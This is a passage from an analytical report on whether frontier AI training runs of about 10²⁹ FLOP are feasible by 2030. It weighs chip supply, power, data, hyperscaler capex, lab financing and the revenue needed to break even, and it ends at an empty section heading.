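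A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs nearly 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as manufacturers had sold in total by the end of 2025. Total sales will be close to 800 million by the start of 2030 if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 270 million if growth slows to 1.5-fold a year after 2026.

A single training run may get a smaller share of those chips than the study assumed. The study had a developer using 80 percent of its chips for one run, which looks high given Epoch AI's later finding that AI power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If a developer has a third of all the chips and uses a third of those for training, its largest run gets 11 percent of the total instead of 26 percent. Even in the slower case, that is about 29 million H100-equivalents, which is enough.

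The same 11 percent leaves much less margin on power. It would give the run 3.3 of the study's 30 gigawatts, well short of the 6 it needs. However, US capacity has grown faster than the study projected, and Epoch AI now considers more than 50 gigawatts for AI plausible by 2030. The run's share of 50 gigawatts would be about 5.5. Power is still the tightest constraint, as the study predicted.

Similarly, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes an International Energy Agency report that finds power production and distribution barely keeping up with AI data centers. Morales counts 93 large sites with a total projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, an average of about half a gigawatt each.

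Many builders avoid the wait for the grid by generating their own electricity. Gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi power Colossus 2. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) identifies 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers. The US added a net total of about 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. At that pace the planned plants would take seven years to build, so many of them probably won't be running by 2030.

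### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Longer runs let developers use more compute without buying more chips. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer runs. Compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and longer runs account for closer to a fifth of that growth.

This source of growth runs out because a long run ties the developer to old methods and old chips. For a fixed release date, starting a month earlier adds a month of computation but means beginning with a less efficient method. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate r, a run of T years that ends on the release date is worth

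T × e^(−rT)

which is highest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI uses threefold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware price-performance, so r = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. At the recent rate of growth, runs reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster research would shorten the best length for a training run. If Anthropic's doubled pace of progress meant a 34-fold yearly gain from algorithms, the best length would fall to about three months. That gain is probably an overestimate, but even a ninefold gain would bring the best length below five months. The 216-day run behind the 6-gigawatt estimate would then be too long, and the developer would need a larger cluster and more power to perform the same FLOP in less time. AI that speeds up research could therefore lower the compute needed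 for a given score while making each large run harder to power.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it, fivefold yearly growth in compute falls to about 3.6-fold. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or linking more of them, but either would put more strain on the power supply. Epoch AI expects growth in run length to slow to 10 to 20 percent a year rather than stop.

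### Sparse models and the supply of text

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, argued in 2025 that text would run out sooner than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. Many recent models are *sparse*, meaning they use only some of their parameters on each token. A sparse model can reach a lower loss than a dense one with the same compute, but training it optimally takes more text per parameter in use. Nesov cited measurements showing that models that use one parameter in eight need about three times as much, and those that use one in 32 need six times as much.

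He also started from a higher base than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, because Meta had found about 40 to be best for Llama 3. Multiplying by three and six gives 120 and 240. With compute C and r tokens per active parameter, the text required is

D = √(C × r/6)

| Training run (FLOP) | Tokens at r = 20 | At r = 120 | At r = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 120 trillion | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
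| 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

When Nesov wrote, the largest disclosed datasets held 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Experiments suggested that a model could train on the same text about five times with little loss of value, and up to 15 times with some benefit. Training five times on 40 trillion tokens gives 200 trillion, which is half of what the sparsest model needs in the first row and a fourteenth of what it needs in the last. The experiments used datasets of under a trillion tokens, and repetition may help less with larger ones, which already contain many versions of the same facts.

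Nesov's figures are for the ideal amount of text, though, and a developer with less can train a larger model on it. For a dense model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on only 200 trillion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts roughly the same loss as if the developer had 40 percent less compute and all the text it needed. The formula is based on far smaller runs, and the penalty would be larger for sparse models. Still, a shortage of text is a less serious obstacle than a shortage of power, which would prevent the run.

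Developers can also have models write new training text. Epoch AI considered a model that uses ten times the usual compute per answer by reasoning step by step before it writes. Its text may then be as good as that of a model trained with ten times more compute, and a new model of that size could be trained on it. Producing the text would take about as much compute as the training itself, so the whole project would need about twice the compute of training alone.

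Training on synthetic data works best where a program can check the results, as in mathematics and coding, because the developer can discard the failures. When models train on unchecked synthetic text, errors can build up until each new model is worse than the last. In 2024 nobody had shown synthetic data working for the main training of a frontier model, and the study left it out of its estimates.

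Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. If half of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP budget goes to reinforcement learning, the sparsest model in the table needs 2,000 trillion tokens for pretraining instead of 2,800 trillion. The developer then needs many tasks with reliable checks, which are scarce for most office work.

### Lead times

| Item | Typical time |
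|---|---|
| New transmission line | about 10 years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the US grid | about 5 years |
| Power station of more than 3 gigawatts | about 5 years |
| Gas or solar plant | under 2 years |
| Electrical transformers | up to 2 years |
| Gigawatt-scale data center, from empty land | 2 years or less |
| From finished roof to working computers | about 5 months |
| Final training run | 3 to 9 months |

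The times for power equipment come from the 2024 study, and strong demand may have lengthened them since. The data center times come from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. Construction can move quickly, as it did at Colossus 2, where workers began clearing the land in February 2025 and had 239 megawatts running by October and 946 by the following June.

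Given these times, a 216-day run that finishes by the end of 2029 needs its cluster ready by the end of May that year, so construction should start by about May 2027. A new power plant that supplies the cluster through the grid would have had to join the connection queue in 2024. A developer that doesn't already control a site with enough power will have to generate its own or link several smaller sites.

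A buyer of millions of chips may also have to reserve supply a year or two ahead, because in 2024 memory makers had already sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory until 2026. The developer also has to start generating synthetic data before the run. If the same cluster did this with the amount of compute Epoch AI estimated, the machines would have to be ready 216 days earlier, in October 2028, and a two-year construction project would already be late. But generating text doesn't require one large site, so a developer can spread that work over older data centers.

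Power takes the longest to secure but costs far less than the computers it runs. Epoch AI put the capital cost of a gas plant at about $0.9 billion per gigawatt in 2024, or $2.5 billion with carbon capture, compared with $38 billion for a gigawatt of computers and their buildings. A planner can therefore secure land and power early for a small part of the total cost, and wait for the results of the next smaller run before deciding on most of the chips.

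## Finding the money: how long spending can keep growing

Chips account for most of a plan's cost, but AI labs seldom buy them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computers from cloud companies, mainly the *hyperscalers*, the few that own the largest fleets of data centers. A large training run therefore needs hyperscalers that are willing to build data centers and a lab that can keep paying to use them.

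### What the industry spends

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capex that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reported for the third quarter of 2026. The total was over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies have also raised their full-year forecasts since January.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
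|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald's figures imply that hyperscaler capex totaled about $250 billion in 2024. It grew by about 70 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which would make that year's total roughly $425 billion. The forecast for 2026 is about 70 percent higher again. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers will probably spend a trillion dollars between them that year.

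The research firm TrendForce gives higher totals because it also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). In October, it put capital spending by all nine companies at $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent from 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

The five extra companies probably don't explain the whole difference. If TrendForce used the same figures for the first four, spending by the other five would have risen from about $40 billion in 2025 to about $227 billion in 2026, which is hard to believe. Totals also depend on whether analysts include leased equipment and spending unrelated to AI, and whether they use calendar years or each company's financial year. Only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud division. Meta is paying for a fifth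 of two data center projects with a combined cost of $41 billion and will lease them once they open, so much of that cost may never appear in its capex.

Until recently, the four largest companies could easily pay for their building with the cash their businesses brought in. Their *free cash flow*, the cash left after capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Adding back the roughly $635 billion they spent on capex over the same 12 months gives at most about $700 billion of cash from operations. If capex reaches a trillion dollars in 2027, that cash will have to grow by more than 40 percent, or the companies will have to borrow or draw on savings.

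Shareholders have reacted unevenly. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that after the October results, shares in Google's parent company fell almost 13 percent in a day and Amazon's fell about 7 percent, partly because growth was weak in Google's search business and Amazon's non-cloud businesses. Shares in Microsoft, which is also spending heavily, rose about 4 percent.

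### How little of it pays for training runs

Most of this capacity goes to uses other than frontier models, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers with the most compute in December 2025. The last column below assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide, Epoch AI's estimate if chips enter use three months after their sale.

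| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
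| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

If chips take six months to start work, only 12 million were operating and the five developers' share was about half.

Much of that 38 percent serves customers. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025. If the other four did the same, the five companies' research and development took 19 percent of the world's AI compute. If final training runs took 9.6 to 22.6 percent of that, as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, they used about 2 to 4 percent of the world's AI compute. A trillion dollars of yearly capex would therefore support training runs costing far less than a trillion dollars.

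### What the labs have promised to pay

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 77 percent more than in the second (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). About $5.0 billion of that was for compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute from multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

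That price difference gives a lab a reason to commit years ahead. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The table uses the breakdown in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

| When payment falls due | Amount |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
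| October 2027 to the end of 2030 | $377.7 billion |
| Almost entirely 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion |

Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that don't fix a dollar amount. Reports from late October gave much lower totals, from $475 billion to $750 billion, because the first version of the filing left the total blank. Global Data Center Hub (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the partial figures overlapped, so readers couldn't add them up to get the total.

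The $895 billion in commitments is more than the $830 billion price of the cluster that a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need in four years, but it covers rent and power over almost two decades, and most of the computers will serve customers or run experiments. If half of the $69.8 billion for the next 12 months goes to R&D, and final runs take the same 9.6 to 22.6 percent of that half, they would get $3.4 billion to $7.9 billion in total. That would pay for a run about four to ten times the size of Grok 4, but the planned run is a thousand times its size.

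The committed payments also grow more slowly than the leading labs' compute has grown. Anthropic's third-quarter spending is equivalent to $39 billion a year. Its commitments for the next 12 months are 1.8 times that, and its commitments for the rest of the decade average about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times the 12-month figure. However, these figures are a minimum, and Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026.

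### Who carries the debt

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The lessors pay for the buildings and chips, often with borrowed money, and lenders accept the risk largely because Anthropic has promised to pay the rent. Global Data Center Hub compares this to a developer financing a shopping mall by showing the bank a store chain's lease.

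By renting computers, the lab avoids the initial outlay but keeps much of the risk. Some of its contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the computers. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the lab's own customers can mostly cut their usage or leave at short notice. If demand fell by a third, the lab's income would fall within months while its rent stayed the same. If the lab then stopped paying, the computers' owner would still have the debt and might be able to rent the computers to others only at a lower price.

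The contracts also vary in length. Anthropic leases chips for five years from Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, but some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements last 20 years and require it to pay uncapped fuel costs. If Anthropic defaults on a chip lease, a lender can resell the chips, whereas a gas plant next to an empty data center has few other buyers.

Some suppliers also lend Anthropic money to buy their products and services. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's loans cover chip rent and that Anthropic adds the 9 percent interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion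 at once and repaid everything after five years, it would pay about $65 billion.

Another method keeps the debt out of both the lab's and the hyperscaler's accounts. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June. A company created for the purpose would borrow the money, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would support the safest part of the debt in case the used chips were worth less than expected. I found no confirmation that the deal closed.

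Labs also face risk from their suppliers. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance, buildings or permits. Almost all of those payments fall after September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors contrast this with Anthropic's rental from SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic could therefore lose its present computers before it knows whether the replacements will arrive. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. Musk competes with those companies to sell compute, but if he is right, some of the conditional capacity won't be delivered.

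Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders, competitors and customers. If demand for Anthropic's models fell, the three companies' income from renting it computers and the value of their shares in it would both fall. They might also want their computers back for their own models in the same conditions that make Anthropic's plan look best.

A lab never has to repay the money it raises from shareholders. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its November listing raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Together these total about $228 billion, or half of the payments due by the end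 of 2030. Customers or new investors have to cover the rest, as well as salaries and the company's other expenses.

### Growing by taking a larger share

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so part of the company's growth came from taking a larger share of that stock. Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that this source of growth will soon run out. If labs with a share s₀ grow by a factor g each year and the world's stock grows by a factor w, their share after t years is

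s = s₀ × (g/w)ᵗ

In his example, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's compute. Their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the industry produces chips.

The starting share matters less than the growth rates, but it is reasonable. According to the September estimates, the two labs had 18 percent of 16 million H100-equivalents, or 24 percent if only 12 million were operating.

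| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to go from 20% to 40% | Years to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 | 7.6 |

Tripling is about right for growth in the world's stock of AI compute in 2026 but looks too high for 2027. If chips' performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year and their share of capex stays the same, spending in 2026 expands the stock by a factor of 2.7 to 3. The forecasts for 2027, a trillion dollars from four companies or $1.5 trillion from nine, imply a factor of only 2.3 to 2.6. Labs whose compute still grows fourfold a year would then reach the limit of the world's stock sooner than in You's example.

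It is harder to tell whether the labs' compute is still growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's spending is set to triple in 2026. If each dollar rents 30 percent more compute than last year, its compute will grow about fourfold, but the price of renting an H100 has risen this year, so growth may be closer to threefold. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill has also tripled since the first quarter, although about half of the latest bill was charged at the higher short-term price.

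The two labs also can't realistically reach 80 percent, because other companies have long contracts for much of the world's compute, and Google and Meta need a large part of their chips for their own products. If the limit is 50 percent, the labs reach it in a little over three years in You's example, or in two years if the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year. Both periods start at the end of 2025, so growth from taking a larger share of the world's compute might end between the beginning of 2028 and early 2029. It would end sooner if a third lab grew as fast.

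You's analysis treats the two growth rates as independent, but hyperscalers build partly because labs place orders. Labs that sign enough leases could raise the world's growth rate and delay the date, if someone pays for the additional building.

### What fourfold growth would cost after that

Once the labs' share stops rising, their compute can grow fourfold a year only if the industry's chip output does too. You's conclusion was that capex would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. It would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 (4/1.49) if performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year, or 3.1 if it improves 30 percent, which Epoch AI mentions as the historical rate. The table starts from You's figure of perhaps $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027 and assumes the 49 percent gain.

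| Yearly growth in capex | Yearly growth in new compute | Capex in 2028 | Capex in 2029 | Capex in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 times | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 60% | 2.4 times | $1.6 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| 100% | 3.0 times | $2.0 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $8.0 trillion |
| 170% | 4.0 times | $2.7 trillion | $7.3 trillion | $20 trillion |

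A trillion dollars is almost 1 percent of the world's yearly output, so the third row reaches nearly 8 percent of today's output in 2030. This happens to match Aschenbrenner's forecast of $8 trillion for that year. The last row would take close to a fifth. In You's view, growth of this kind would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

Slower growth in spending doesn't stop progress, because new chips add to the ones already running. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in one year and spending then stayed flat. Because chips keep improving, the stock would still double in the next year and grow by about 75 percent in the year after, ignoring chips that wear out.

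Even if capex stays flat or rises slowly, the industry could still fund a very large run by concentrating its spending on one. The $830 billion cluster for a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about a fifth of all capex in 2030 if spending grows 60 percent a year, and almost half if it grows 20 percent. The smaller run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 needs a cluster costing $154 billion to $330 billion. That is 4 to 19 percent of 2030 capex, depending on the cluster's cost and how fast capex grows, so a lab can finance this run without taking most of the industry's spending. The larger run requires either rapid growth in capex or an exceptional willingness to bet on one developer.

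### How far a slowdown would delay the endpoint

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower spending would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve because labs run experiments, so their growth depends on experimental compute. After an adjustment of some months, the two grow in a fixed proportion r:

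growth of A = r × growth of experimental compute

If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, the equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + r) × growth of total compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

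They give γ as about 0.454 and r as about 0.95. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original figure of seven months. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon 7.7-fold, close to the sevenfold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With no change in algorithms, a tenfold increase in training compute would lengthen the horizon only 2.8-fold.

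Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the simple trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
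| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because models would reach the easier ones while compute was still growing quickly. A plan with a stricter endpoint would also be delayed more, for the same reason.

Progress has since been faster than either version of the forecast. A working week is about a quarter of a working month, so with task length doubling every seven months, the simple trend would have reached one-week tasks about 14 months before one-month tasks, in late 2027 or 2028. The slowdown would have delayed one-week tasks to around 2030. METR measured the best models at tasks of about a week in November 2026, and only large errors in its task lengths would remove a lead of a year or more.

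One likely reason is that the model leaves out AI's own contribution to research. It treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, which, as Whitfill and colleagues note, rules out a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development on a fixed number of chips. They also tried adding human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6-fold a year, and found that halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But AI labor can grow much faster than a human staff. If total research labor grew tenfold a year, the same equation gives a slowdown of about 28 percent. METR has tentatively found that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so this is more than a theoretical possibility. Progress would still depend partly on compute, since AI systems doing research need chips to run on.

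The model may also be too optimistic. In tests on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods, the relation between compute and horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, but it flattened somewhat at the top. Allowing for diminishing returns raised the delay to one-week tasks from two years to seven. November's result counts against that version too, at least for the period before any slowdown begins.

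A more basic weakness is that compute and the horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the data can't show what would happen to one if the other slowed. The proportional relation between them therefore comes largely from the model's assumptions. The spending projection is also uncertain, given how quickly Anthropic's commitments grew in six months. And a lab whose total compute stops growing can still move chips from serving customers to training for a while, though it would lose some of the revenue that pays for the chips.

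A planner can use the delays to test whether the financing would hold up. If a lab borrows at 9 percent, adds the interest to the debt and reaches its endpoint four years late, it owes 41 percent more than it would have on schedule. If it is seven years late, it owes 83 percent more, and its five-year chip leases have already ended.

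## Estimating the return: revenue, depreciation and break-even

Lenders and shareholders can carry a cluster for a few years, but eventually customers have to pay for it, and they have to do so before the chips are obsolete. The revenue this takes each year is

revenue needed = capex × (1 ÷ asset life + required return) ÷ margin

*Depreciation* is the value that equipment loses as it ages, and the formula spreads it evenly over the asset's life. The margin is the share of revenue left after every cost except depreciation, so electricity, staff and sales come out first. With $1 trillion of capex, a five-year life, a required return of 10 percent and a margin of 50 percent, the calculation is

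$1 trillion × (0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 0.50 = $600 billion a year

| Asset life | 35% margin | 50% margin | 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1,240 billion | $867 billion | $619 billion |
| 5 years | $857 billion | $600 billion | $429 billion |
| 7 years | $694 billion | $486 billion | $347 billion |

The formula applies the 10 percent to the whole trillion every year, even after the owner has recovered most of it. Equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, would lower the requirement to $528 billion a year. The formula also assumes that customers pay in full from the first day. If the cluster earns nothing in its first year, the amount to recover grows to $1.1 trillion, and the owner needs $770 billion a year over the remaining four years.

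The $600 billion pays for only one year's purchases. An industry that spends $1 trillion every year will have five years' worth of chips in service, and by the same formula it needs $3 trillion a year.

### How quickly a chip loses its value

A chip may run for ten years, but for estimating returns, its useful life ends when customers will no longer pay enough to rent it. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), lists the useful life of AI chips among the few assumptions that most affect the size of the build-out.

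An owner who correctly estimates a cluster's useful life at five years can still overestimate its return by expecting the same income every year. Clusters' performance per dollar has improved by about 34 percent a year. If rental prices fell to match, a chip would earn 25 percent less each year. To collect the $3 trillion it needs over five years, the trillion-dollar cluster would have to bring in $990 billion in its first year and about $310 billion in its fifth. First-year income of $600 billion would seem to be enough, because five such years would total $3 trillion, but the cluster would collect only $1.8 trillion.

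The investment firm Sequoia Capital warned in *AI's $600B Question* in 2024 that buyers were overestimating what an H100 would be worth three or four years later, because better chips were coming. H100 rents instead rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026 because of a shortage. Old chips hold their value while customers can't get enough new ones, but they could lose it quickly once supply catches up.

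### Why the published estimates disagree

Sequoia's $600 billion matches the formula's result only by coincidence. Sequoia doubles Nvidia's yearly revenue to include the rest of the data center, then doubles it again so that the company selling AI services keeps a 50 percent margin. This gives the total that customers must pay over the equipment's whole life, with no return for investors. *AI’s $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026), an update by the same writer, makes this explicit and arrives at $1.5 trillion for one year's capex of about $750 billion.

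Goldman Sachs published two figures in September 2026 that look much lower. 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026) reports that the largest US builders need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even. 赵's *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* describes a more detailed Goldman study of six companies' capex in 2026 and 2027, which estimates that they need $465 billion to $476 billion of revenue a year to earn a 15 percent return.

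| Estimate | Capex it covers | Revenue needed | Return to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital, 2024 | about $300 billion | $600 billion in total | none |
| dcahn, July 2026 | about $750 billion | $1.5 trillion in total | none |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | $1.73 trillion | about $307 billion a year | none |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | $1.73 trillion | $465–476 billion a year | 15% |

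The third row is the detailed study's zero-return case, $920 billion over the three years from 2028 to 2030. The $300 billion figure probably comes from this case. An investor who only gets their money back still loses the interest they could have earned elsewhere, so the fourth row is the better target.

The steps behind it are:

1. Chips, servers and networking cost $1.21 trillion and last five years, so they lose $242 billion a year. Land and buildings cost $518 billion and last 15 years, which adds $35 billion.
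2. A 15 percent return comes to $129.5 billion after tax, or $164 billion before it. That is 15 percent of $863 billion, half the outlay, which is roughly what remains undepreciated on average.
3. Running costs are $836 million per gigawatt. At $42 billion of capex per gigawatt the money buys 41 gigawatts, so this adds $34 billion.

These add up to about $475 billion. Running costs take only 7 percent of revenue, so the margin in the break-even formula would be 93 percent. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one gigawatt costs $613 million a year, which leaves little of the $836 million for anything except upkeep. Goldman's total therefore covers owning and running a data center, but almost none of the research, staff and sales costs of a company that develops models. With a 50 percent margin, the same depreciation and return would require $880 billion in revenue a year.

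Spread over five years, dcahn's $1.5 trillion also comes to $300 billion a year. But it pays for less than half as much capex as Goldman's $300 billion, mostly because of the difference in margin, and partly because Goldman assumes a longer life for buildings.

Goldman's annual target rises by $161 billion, to about $635 billion, if the chips last three years instead of five. The study leaves out leases and other commitments that don't appear on the companies' balance sheets. Zhao estimates that these total about $3 trillion across the industry.

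At current prices, the target looks easy to reach. It requires $11.6 billion of revenue per gigawatt, while Morgan Stanley assumes that rented chips bring in $22.9 billion. 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026) also reports that computing now sells for well above Goldman's long-run assumption. Goldman expects owners to sell 60 percent of their capacity in 2028 and 85 percent by 2030. An owner with hardware like that in Colossus 2 would need about $1.50 per H100-hour, while customers were paying $2.35 in March 2026.

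But if rents fell in step with a 34 percent yearly improvement in performance per dollar, they would go from $2.35 to $1.50 in a year and a half, before Goldman's three-year period begins. Chips bought in 2027 will do more work per gigawatt, which lowers the break-even price, so rents would take longer to fall to it. The return on this capex depends heavily on whether the shortage lasts.

Goldman's main reassurance is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already hold $1.69 trillion in signed cloud contracts, well above the $1 trillion of revenue they need for their share. But much of this comes from a few AI labs, which can pay only if their own customers or investors supply the money.

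### What the labs earn

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the combined *run rate* of the two largest labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue converted to a yearly rate. It was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Companies of this size have almost never grown so fast. The total mixes two accounting methods, since OpenAI counts only its own cut when customers buy through a cloud company, while Anthropic counts the full price.

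Anthropic's filings give a firmer picture for 2026. The first-quarter operating loss and compute ratio below follow from the company's nine-month totals.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.8 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
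| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.4 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Anthropic lost $567 million in the third quarter, including about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit. Nolan reports that its adjusted margin, which also excludes share-based pay, fell from 19 to 15 percent, largely because of expensive short-term compute.

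Neither margin shows whether a typical sale is profitable. Sacra, which tracks private companies, points out that the compute figure includes more than the cost of serving customers. A lab that stopped training new models would look more profitable at first, but would then lose customers to better models.

Growth within the third quarter may have been much slower than 47 percent suggests. Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. If July's revenue was a twelfth of that, revenue for August and September totaled $11.5 billion, which implies growth of about 4 percent a month, compared with an average of about 33 percent a month from January to July. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, came to a similar conclusion from an early report of the results. Anthropic hasn't published the July figure, and if it was too high, later growth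 was faster.

OpenAI's revenue growth has slowed too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate hadn't changed in two months and that quarterly performance was almost 20 percent below OpenAI's projections. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* describes the September level as already lower than OpenAI had signaled to investors.

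If AI labs supply 40 percent of Goldman's target of $475 billion a year and spend 58 percent of their revenue on compute and infrastructure, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, they would need revenue of about $330 billion a year. That is roughly three times the August run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. At the growth rates of 2024 and 2025, they would reach that revenue in about a year. At Anthropic's implied late-summer growth rate, they would need more than two years, which is still within Goldman's period.

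### A share of the world's wages

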